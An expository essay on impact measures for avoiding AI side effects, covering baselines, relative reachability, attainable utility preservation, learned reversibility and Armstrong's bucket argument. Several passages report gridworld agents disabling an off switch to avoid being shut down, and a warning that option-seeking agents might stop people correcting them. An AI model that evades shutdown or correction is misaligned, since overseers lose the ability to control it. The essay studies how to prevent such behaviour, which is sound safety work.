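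In the comments on Krakovna's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline, so that the agent would depart from a bad default and protect a good one. Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default rather than what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no incentive to prevent them. If someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the agent is not responsible for the death. Specifying what *should* happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

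This is a good answer to the objection that using a baseline means endorsing the default. Designers who want the robot to rescue children can also put that in the task reward. But the answer relies on the moral rule that an agent is responsible for what it does, not for what it allows. That rule is more plausible for a passing delivery robot than for a robot lifeguard. It also doesn't settle which default to use. When the car reaches the red light, the pedestrian's death is the default under the stepwise baseline but counts as the agent's doing under the inaction baseline. Both comparisons are well defined, and neither formula mentions human wishes. Krakovna prefers the inaction baseline because she wants the agent to stop.

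The sushi test depends on a similar judgement. Leaving the dish on the belt is right because the diner should be free to eat it, and Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that interference has a lot to do with human autonomy. If the belt were carrying a bottle of bleach towards a toddler, the starting-state baseline would give the better result.

The default also carries information about what people want. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get with no agent deployed. They give two reasons, besides the improvements people have already made to their surroundings, why the world without the agent tends to suit people. People keep improving it, and evolution fitted human needs to conditions on Earth, such as the oxygen in the air.

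By 2021, Krakovna was not satisfied with any existing baseline and thought designers might have to settle for one that is "not too bad in practice". Some recent work lets people choose the baseline explicitly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action that designers can specify in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the side effects of software agents relative to a null action or a "contractually identified no-op". The contract also lists what counts as affected, such as financial ledgers and databases. The parties could agree, for example, that leaving an invoice unpaid counts as doing nothing, though the supplier who is owed the money might not accept that choice.

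## Penalising lost options: relative reachability

Whichever baseline the designers choose, they also need a deviation measure. The simplest one that Krakovna and colleagues tested is *unreachability*, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It is 0 if the agent is already in that state and 1 if it can never return there. Earlier work on safe exploration used a similar rule, which forbids actions that make the agent's starting state too hard to reach.

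Unreachability can't exceed 1, so it is insensitive to the size of the damage. If a robot breaks one of a hundred vases in a room, it can no longer restore the starting state, so its penalty is already at the maximum and breaking the other ninety-nine doesn't increase it. With the stepwise baseline, each separate breakage brings a new penalty, but a robot that tips over a shelf of a hundred vases in one step gets no larger a penalty than if the shelf had held one.

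### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to consider every state the agent could have gone to, instead of only the way back. They first define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over π of E[γⁿ]

Here *n* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor. The maximum selects the best policy for getting there. If the agent is already in *y*, *n* is 0 and the reachability is 1. If there is no route, *n* is infinite and the reachability is 0. If a robot could mend a broken vase in 20 steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of the mended state is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. In the undiscounted form γ is 1 and *R* is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach *y*, so the mended state has a reachability of 1.

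Unreachability is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline. *Relative reachability* is an average over all *N* possible states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) · Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

For each state *x*, the difference in the brackets is how much less reachable *x* is now than it would be from the baseline. Taking the larger of this difference and 0 discards the states that have become easier to reach, so gains don't cancel losses.

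Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only the second broken". With undiscounted reachability, it has lost two of the four states, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 1/2. The discounted penalty is slightly smaller, (1 + γ)/4, because reaching "only the second broken" from the baseline would have taken a step.

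Breaking the second vase as well raises the penalty to 3/4. The penalty therefore increases with the amount of damage, but less than one might expect. With a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so after *k* breakages the undiscounted penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first ten breakages bring it to 0.999 and the other ninety together add less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken ten vases has almost no reason to spare the rest.

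A logarithmic scale would make every vase count equally. *Empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, uses one. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that new options can offset lost ones. If the agent destroys the sushi on the conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead, it may have as many options as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not apply. Relative reachability counts each lost state even if the agent gains others.

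Ignoring gains also has a drawback. In another test world, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. This is presumably because the idle agent in the baseline gets switched off, so staying on can only add options. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

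### The box in the corner

The main test of magnitude was a gridworld based on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth a reward of 50, and each move reduces the reward by 1. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't move it again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards.

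Neither path lets the agent restore the starting state. It can push the box back from the right, but then it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths, and the longer path only takes more moves. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

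The results matched this reasoning. On a scale where 1 means the safe path and 0 means the corner, agents with no penalty scored 0, as did those with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1 under all three, as did those with attainable utility, which generalises the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ separately for each penalty, so a badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain why the unreachability penalty failed.

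Krakovna told AXRP that the impossibility of restoring the starting state might look like an artefact of this small world, but that it illustrates the important point that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, and a box in a corner has lost all of it. The experiment shows that relative reachability can rank these outcomes, but not that the ranking always agrees with what people want. The ranking of the two paths would stay the same even if the owner stored boxes in the corner.

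### How the description of the world sets the weights

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. This is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states.

Suppose a world contains only a vase, which is either intact or broken. Breaking it makes one of the two states unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. A more detailed description of the same world might also include which of 100 patterns is painted on the vase, where the agent can repaint it at will as long as it is intact. There are then 101 states, and breaking the vase makes the 100 intact ones unreachable. The penalty rises to 100/101, or about 0.99, although only the description has changed.

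More detail can also lower the penalty. Suppose the designers list one state for the intact vase and 99 for different arrangements of its pieces. If the agent can rearrange the pieces freely, breaking the vase makes only one of the 100 states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.01. Using the finest possible description wouldn't fix this, because there are far more ways for a vase to be in pieces than to be whole.

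The choice of detail also affects the relative penalties for breaking different objects. Suppose a room contains an antique vase, described only as intact or broken, and a cheap mug that can be repainted in any of 100 patterns. Breaking the mug is then penalised about twice as much as breaking the vase. The designers can't correct this with λ, which multiplies both penalties by the same number. Whoever writes the list of states therefore makes a judgement about what matters, perhaps without meaning to, even if every state gets equal weight. A list taken from a simulator built for another purpose may reflect no one's values, but the resulting weights then have the same weakness as other value-free weights.

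Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight in the sum and learning the weights from human feedback. In the painted vase example, a weight of 0.005 for each pattern and 0.5 for the broken state would bring the penalty back to 1/2. But choosing these weights requires knowing that the patterns hardly matter and the breakage does. Learned weights would put human preferences into the formula itself, so the measure would no longer be value-agnostic even in the weakest sense.

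Krakovna told AXRP she was not certain that learning such weights would be easier than value learning in general. But she thought a separate term for low impact might make the agent's reward function easier for people to interpret.

### What the calculation requires

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical outside gridworlds. Their program stores the reachability of every state from every other state. A room with ten objects that can each be in ten places has ten billion states, and therefore 10²⁰ pairs. The agents learned reachability by recording the routes they found, which assumes a world without chance events. They also needed a simulator to work out the baseline. The discounted form counts only the time it takes to reach a state, so it would treat a state one step away as almost fully available even if reaching it meant a huge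 loss of reward.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states. They also define a version for large worlds that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If δ is the distance between the two states, the credit is e^(−δ), so a replacement vase at a distance of 0.1 from the original counts for about 0.90, and one at a distance of 3 for about 0.05. Someone has to choose the representative states or the distance measure. A measure based on shape and colour would give nearly full credit for replacing an heirloom with a good copy, even though the owner might not value the copy as highly.

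### Learning reversibility from experience

Later researchers tried to avoid the list of states and the simulator by having agents learn what is reversible from recorded behaviour. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes. Walking around a room is about as likely in one direction as in the other, so it leaves the number unchanged. Vases break but don't reassemble themselves, so breaking one raises it. The penalty is λ times any rise. In a small gridworld, the number rose by roughly the same amount for each vase the agent destroyed, so a hundred broken vases counted about a hundred times as much as one, which isn't the case under relative reachability.

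Which changes the network treats as irreversible depends on whose behaviour it learns from. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. From recordings of the master at work, the network could learn that vases go from broken to whole, and the agent would then incur a penalty for mending them. Recordings of random behaviour avoid this problem but may miss much of a complex world. When the experimenters added a clock to the state, the network also partly tracked it. And since the penalty has no baseline, the agent would incur it whenever the diner ate the sushi, and so would have a reason to interfere.

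Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a classifier to guess which of two observations came first. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass falling off a table and shattering. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the order is certain and the fall counts as irreversible. A rubber ball would bounce back up, so either order is equally likely. An agent using the classifier either is penalised for actions that seem irreversible or has to choose again until it finds one that doesn't.

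In one test, walking on grass spoiled it permanently, and agents with the penalty learned to keep to a stone path. Agents that had to choose again never stepped on the grass, even during training. In Sokoban, an agent with the penalty solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible move, so the penalty evidently didn't prevent necessary ones. Grinsztajn and colleagues had to choose how certain the classifier must be before an action counts as irreversible, and they argue that the right threshold depends on the task. Their penalty also depends on how clearly an action is irreversible, not on how much it destroys, so tipping over the shelf of a hundred vases would again be penalised about as much as breaking one.

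Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that such a classifier may mistake one agent's habits for facts about the world. They instead record how often the agent gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps after taking each action there, and they return the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. This reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a small gridworld with a cliff. However, most of the reduction came from returning the agent to its previous state, which is possible in a simulation but not for a robot that has just broken a vase.

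Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify a more basic flaw in learning from the order of events. Once an object has fallen off a table and lies on the floor, each moment looks like the one before, so the classifier can't tell whether the object is merely at rest or permanently out of the robot's reach. To find out, they save a simulator's state and search for a way back, so they again depend on the kind of tool that learned methods were supposed to replace.

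Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents that use software, where it is less clear what "undo" means. An agent that sends an email can restore its mailbox exactly by deleting the message from the outbox. If the list of states covers only the mailbox, relative reachability is then zero. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) nevertheless classes sending an email as irreversible, because the recipients have read it.

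In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools into five levels of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Some of the differences were over whether outside observers matter and who can carry out the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that reversibility is no substitute for severity. For example, an agent that turns off a family's heating on a winter night can turn it back on in the morning. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty may be zero throughout, even though the family spent the night in the cold.

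## Preserving the ability to pursue many goals: attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) considers how well the agent could still do at various goals, whereas relative reachability considers which states it can still reach. The designers choose auxiliary reward functions and penalise the agent for changing how much reward it could obtain under each, but never ask it to pursue them. Relative reachability is roughly the special case where each state has its own auxiliary reward function, which rewards the agent for being there, and the penalty applies only to losses.

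### The penalty and its scale

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the measure as follows. For an auxiliary reward function *R*ᵢ, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the attainable utility after action *a*, which is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under *R*ᵢ if it took *a* in state *s* and then did whatever *R*ᵢ rewards most. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op. Then

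PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) |

SCALE(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where *R* is the task reward. The comparison is with doing nothing at this step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction.

Suppose the robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it has three auxiliary reward functions, with these invented attainable utilities:

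| Auxiliary reward function | Do nothing | Take a step round the vase | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Third | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

SCALE is 24, so the scaled penalty is 0.25 for breaking the vase and about 0.008 for each step round it. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the robot loses about 0.17 for breaking the vase and less than 0.01 for each step round it. If crossing the room earns a reward of 1 and the way round is two steps longer, the robot loses only about 0.02 to delay and extra penalties by taking the detour, so it goes round the vase.

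The second function favours states in which the vase is broken, but breaking the vase hardly raises that function's attainable utility, because the robot could wait one step and break the vase on the next.

Dividing by SCALE makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, since doubling every reward doubles both PENALTY and SCALE. But adding a constant to every reward, which is just as arbitrary, still changes the scaled penalty. If the designers add 0.1 to the auxiliary reward of every state, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but with a discount factor of 0.996 every attainable utility rises by 25. SCALE goes from 24 to 99, and the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls to about a quarter of what it was. Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids this problem, but then someone must decide what counts as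 mild.

### Why arbitrary goals might protect the right one

The method assumes that the designers will get the task reward wrong at first. They give the agent a reward function, watch what it does, correct the function and try again. A mistake does little lasting harm unless the agent has meanwhile destroyed something it needs for the right goal. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, its designers can quickly rewrite the reward function, but the robot still can't make the widgets they wanted.

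Turner and colleagues' central claim is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even without knowing anything about which one is right. This requires attainable utilities to be correlated, so that an action that greatly changes one tends to change many others. Everyday examples suggest that they are. A broken machine interferes with making any kind of widget, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Such changes probably also affect how well the agent could pursue the true reward function, which nobody can write down.

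### Gains, losses and the off switch

AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Nobody minds if the agent becomes better at pursuing the right goal, but Turner and colleagues argue that the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. As in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, a penalty on losses alone doesn't stop an agent from avoiding shutdown, because staying on only raises what it can attain.

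Turner's later essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* says that in 2018 there was no clear principled reason for penalising gains, although doing so seemed to give good results. The essay then justifies the penalty on the grounds that an agent that gains a lot of control over the future often makes life harder for other agents.

But some gains help everyone. Suppose a delivery robot in an office block could repair a broken lift. The repair would let it reach every floor, and might raise the total of its attainable utilities from 24 to 30. If AUP compares utilities over a long enough period to include the whole gain, it penalises the repair as much as damage that lowered the total to 18. The designers can outweigh the penalty by rewarding the repair, but only if they think of it beforehand. Otherwise the robot has a reason to leave the lift broken. AUP gives the same penalty for evading the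 off switch and repairing the lift if both raise the agent's attainable utilities equally, and only somebody who knows what the people in the building want could tell them apart.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds:

- *Options*: reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, much like the box in the relative reachability experiment.
- *Damage*: reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
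- *Correction*: leave an off switch alone, although the episode will then end before the agent can reach its goal.
- *Offset*: rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and don't put it back.
- *Interference*: reach a goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a score hidden from the agent deducted 2 if it caused the side effect. Each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, so it contained no information about crates, people or switches. The experimenters used thirty such functions by default, but five were enough. They argue that if attainable utilities were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

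To find out which parts of the design mattered, they changed them one at a time:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
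| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent without a penalty passed Offset and Interference because those two worlds test for faults that a badly designed penalty introduces. Only the other three test whether a penalty prevents something the agent would otherwise do.

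Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results to its baseline and its penalty on gains as well as losses. Relative reachability had the inaction baseline and counted only losses in this study, and they expect that it would also pass all five tests with both of AUP's features. The results therefore don't show that comparing goals works better than comparing states. AUP should, however, need less computation in larger worlds, because it has to learn only one function for each auxiliary goal, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

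The model-free version learned its attainable utilities from experience and had no model to simulate the future. It failed Correction because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting for a single step. After waiting, an agent pursuing almost any auxiliary goal would disable the switch on the next step. If an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, then disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 and waiting one step first is worth 249. The difference is only 1, although an agent that was switched off would lose nearly all of this value. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached the goal in any of the worlds.

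The full AUP agent instead used inaction rollouts up to the ninth step. An agent that has only idled has been switched off by then, so disabling the switch brings a large penalty. This solution needs an accurate model of the world, which the experimenters supplied.

### A single auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most a few dozen states, and Correction has about 19. SafeLife, a set of computer-generated levels based on John Conway's Game of Life, made a larger test possible (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). In Conway's game, each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living one dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating living cells in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green cells, but many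 green patterns are fragile, and disturbing one cell can destroy its neighbours several steps later.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) couldn't give every state a random reward, because there are billions of states and the agent would need far too long to learn what it could attain. They instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. An agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. The autoencoder then learned to compress each image to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent about a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain from different situations, and then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

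The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn, though they aren't sure why. They adjusted their settings only on the first task, which makes the other three a fairer test. However, they scored the agents on the same levels used for training. In another experiment on the first task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even with its worst setting, the AUP agent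 caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty.

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where cells appear at random, the agent usually earned nothing, because it was penalised for changes it hadn't caused. AUP is also more lenient towards changes that the agent can quickly undo. They prove that if an agent can get between two states in at most *k* steps in either direction, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.97, if the agent can move a crate in three steps and put it back in three, moving it changes an attainable utility by at most 2.9, out of a possible 33.

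The experimenters were surprised that a single auxiliary goal worked so well, and its success is good evidence that a penalty can reduce side effects without anyone listing them. Nobody picked the goal, but it wasn't entirely random. An autoencoder that has to summarise an image in one number will tend to pick up whatever varies most in the images, which in SafeLife is likely to involve the patterns of cells. When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a truly random weighting of the image, the results were weaker. Side effects fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, but not at all in the task of removing red cells. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also worked worse than using one, whereas in the gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. The experimenters couldn't explain the difference.

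A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the method would work in more realistic settings, where there may be no obvious no-op and a long period of random exploration may be impractical. A robot that acted at random for 100,000 steps in a real factory could break most of what the penalty was meant to protect.

### What the side-effect score counts

Wainwright and Eckersley's score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those in a simulation where the agent never acted. Because the patterns keep changing, both versions of the grid run for another 1,000 steps while the program records how often each square contains a green cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two resulting patterns, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley call this measure "somewhat ad hoc" and intend it only for testing. They consider it cheating to train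 an agent with a penalty that singles out green cells. The green cells therefore stand for whatever people care about, and the agent has to protect them without being told that they matter.

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, examine a version of the score divided by the number of green cells there would have been without the agent. In their example, the agent places one cell next to a group of green ones and scores 4/7 on a grid with seven green cells. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, one that destroys every green cell scores 1, and one that causes extra green cells to grow can score more than 1. Burden and colleagues remark that whether adding cells is worse than destroying them all depends on what the cells represent and on one's moral philosophy. If the cells represent trees in a park, more of them may be welcome, but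 if they represent patients with an infection, even one more is bad.

A low score can also mean that an agent did very little. Burden and colleagues tested agents without impact penalties on 13,000 episodes. The one with the lowest side-effect score, 0.229, completed only 4% of its tasks, while another completed 71% with a score of 0.243. With the better learning algorithm, side effects were greatest in episodes where the agent earned a medium reward, perhaps because it only partly knew what to do. The score is therefore informative only alongside the task reward, which Turner and colleagues do report. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked what a given percentage reduction in side effects would mean in a more realistic environment. This can't be determined from the score, because it counts the loss of every green cell equally.

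### From random goals to the right one

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues examine the central claim more directly. They imagine an agent that doesn't know the true reward function but has a fixed chance *p* of learning it at each step. They prove that, until it learns the function, the agent does best by maximising

*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) · E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* · E[*V*_R(*s*)]

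with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ. Here *V*_R(*s*) is the attainable utility of state *s* under a possible true reward function *R*, and E is the average over all the functions that might be the true one. The second term gives the agent a reason to keep its options open, as AUP does. However, it also rewards the agent for gaining options, which AUP penalises. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking options in this way might stop people from correcting it, and they don't derive AUP from the theorem. The average also requires a judgement about which goals people might turn out to have, and they acknowledge that this is hard to specify.

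They then drew 1,000 random "true" reward functions and measured how well an agent would do if it learned the true one after ten steps. This test favoured AUP, because the true functions came from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty on 780 of the 1,000 functions. In Damage, it did better on only 493, about half, although it was slightly ahead on average. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ.

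Under a true reward function that penalised the side effect itself, AUP did far better in both worlds. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since AUP was designed to pass these tests. But the results in Damage weaken the central claim. The agent avoided the person, as its designers wanted, yet this policy had almost no advantage for a typical random goal. Even in a tiny world, then, an agent can protect what people care about without being much better at preserving the ability to pursue random goals.

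A variant without the absolute value signs produced the same behaviour in both worlds, which is also puzzling. As printed, its formula penalises gains and rewards losses, so it should encourage an agent to push the crate into the corner. Either the formula contains a misprint, or these worlds can't show which part of the penalty protects the crate.

Like relative reachability, AUP with random rewards depends on how finely the designers describe the world. Suppose the vase is either intact or broken, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in whichever reachable state has the highest reward. The highest of *n* such numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Breaking the vase reduces the number of reachable states from two to one, so the agent's average attainable reward per step falls from 0.67 to 0.50. With the 100 painted patterns added, breaking the vase lowers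 it from 0.99 to 0.50. With 99 arrangements of the pieces instead, the loss is only about 0.0001. Averaging over more random reward functions can't correct this, because these figures are already averages over all of them.

Another difficulty is that AUP measures what the agent can do, not what people can do. If a household robot locks a resident out but keeps a key, the robot's attainable utilities hardly change. *Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts AUP with its own method, which considers what other agents with different abilities could achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that the options AUP protects are the agent's own.

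*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes an experiment in a small gridworld, based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent received a penalty for lowering its attainable utility under random reward functions. When the vat was empty, the agent left it intact 99.5% of the time, as its designers wanted. When a person was trapped inside, the agent still tended to leave the vat intact, and it rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. The rescue rate rose to 99.8% only after the researchers added a separate reward for empathy, based on what the agent would be able to attain in the other person's position.

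Turner has also become more cautious about where AUP will work. In the essay *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner was "pretty optimistic" that AUP would basically solve the problem of side effects for AI systems less capable than humans. In June 2021 Turner added that it would probably solve a significant part of the problem when a single agent works for a single person, but would have problems outside physical settings. A robot that knocks over a nearby shelf has to get round the debris, which affects its attainable utilities, but a program that causes damage on the other side of the world may still be able to do everything it could before.

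No larger test of AUP with uninformative auxiliary rewards seems to have followed SafeLife. The 2025 vat experiment again used small gridworlds. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty of the same form to language-model agents that write code and play text games, but they replace the random rewards with scores from other language models. In the games, these models rate qualities such as honesty and fairness. Overman and Bayati test AUP itself only in a grid of 120 squares, where each auxiliary reward function penalises harm to a different species.

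## The argument that a useful impact measure must contain values

In the water vat experiment, the agent usually left the vat intact even when a person was trapped inside. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) uses the example of a bucket of water to argue that any impact measure will make this kind of mistake unless it includes some human preferences.

### The bucket by the pool

A bucket of water stands at the near edge of a shallow pool. A robot's fastest route to its destination is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket in on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Armstrong asks whether the kick is reversible.

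If a robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool, whether it can undo the effect depends on what people want from the water, though the kick and the splash may be the same in every case. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the mixture will take a lot of difficult work. And if the water comes from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it, because she cares about that particular water.

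Armstrong thinks almost every action is irreversible in the strict sense. People call a change reversible when they can return to a state close enough to the old one that they don't care about the difference. A robot can't apply this test unless it knows which differences people care about.

Armstrong argues that going round the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that avoids everything that might be a large, irreversible loss by some standard can't do anything at all. Walking round the pool also moves dust and air that will never return to their old places, and we can imagine somebody who treasures the dust. The robot has to be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and the kick achieves something valuable, and both conditions depend on what people want.

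The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A value-agnostic impact measure depends only on how the world works and how the designers describe it.
2. Two situations can match in both respects, while people's values make an action right in one and wrong in the other.
3. If the measure, the task reward and λ are the same in both situations, the agent acts the same way in both.
4. Therefore the agent acts wrongly in at least one of them.

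The conclusion also applies to an agent that decides at random, because it is equally likely to kick the bucket in both situations. But each premise is open to an objection, and the objections show how much the argument proves.

### What the measure can respond to

The premise that a value-agnostic measure depends only on the world and its description is nearly true by definition, but it holds only for the strong sense of "value-agnostic", in which no information about preferences enters the method anywhere. Suppose the formula contains no preferences, but the designers visit the widow's house and add "the husband's bath water" to the list of things the robot must track. The robot may then treat her bucket differently from her neighbour's. The designers have put her preferences into the description of the world, and that description affects the penalty, as it does in relative reachability.

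In the comments on Armstrong's post, Turner objected that AUP doesn't require anyone to decide whether salts or molecules matter. An agent that can't observe the whole world would have auxiliary rewards for what its sensors record, not for the underlying state. Krakovna replied that the discussion of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point, that a value-agnostic measure can't detect whether the water is valuable to somebody.

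Her reply relies on the condition that a description of the world must differ between two situations whenever their true rewards differ. The true reward is lower when the robot spills the widow's bath water than when it spills tap water, so a description that records only the water's volume and salts may fail this condition. Designers who don't know the true reward can't check whether their description meets this condition. Defining the rewards over sensor readings doesn't help if the two kinds of water look the same in the robot's camera images.

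The designers could try to meet the condition by recording everything. In a 2019 discussion, Krakovna said she expected this to fail because random reward functions over a very detailed description would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so the penalty would mostly depend on things nobody cares about. An agent that can't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, as people do. But people also can't see a poisonous gas filling a room, and designers might want the agent to detect it, so somebody has to decide which invisible things the agent should notice.

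### Traces that values leave in the world

A more promising objection is that situations rarely match as closely as the argument requires, because what people value usually makes a physical difference. Michael Cohen, another commenter, pointed out that valuable things tend to be expensive to replace. Under most reward functions, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the original, so the loss from spilling the water is roughly the cost of making the mixture again. AUP would therefore penalise the robot more for spilling an expensive mixture than a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way.

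Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives a single reward for using the water in the bucket, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot needs two steps to refill the bucket from the pool, the delay lowers the attainable utility by 2%. If it needs 200 steps to mix the industrial salts again, the attainable utility falls by 87%. The measure correctly penalizes the loss of the industrial water more. But the robot could replace the bath water with water of the same composition in a few steps, so attainable utility would again fall by about 2% for most auxiliary reward functions. It would fall further only for the few that refer to the original molecules. The measure therefore gives this irreparable loss about the same penalty as spilling tap water.

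Donald Hobson, also in the comments, proposed looking at later consequences. If somebody is about to pour the water into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, a tiny difference in the bucket leads to an enormous difference later. In an ordinary swimming pool, the same difference disappears among the eddies.

Hobson sketched a test of reversibility based on quantities that are useful for making simple predictions. In a model of the solar system, the total energy and the positions of the largest bodies help a lot in predicting what will happen next, but a scrambled code calculated from the position of every object soon helps very little. Suppose the robot has one hour to act and another hour to undo what it did. An action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the useful quantities close to what they would have been had it done nothing.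 Whether the reactor still works is one of these quantities, so spilling the reactor's water doesn't count as reversible.

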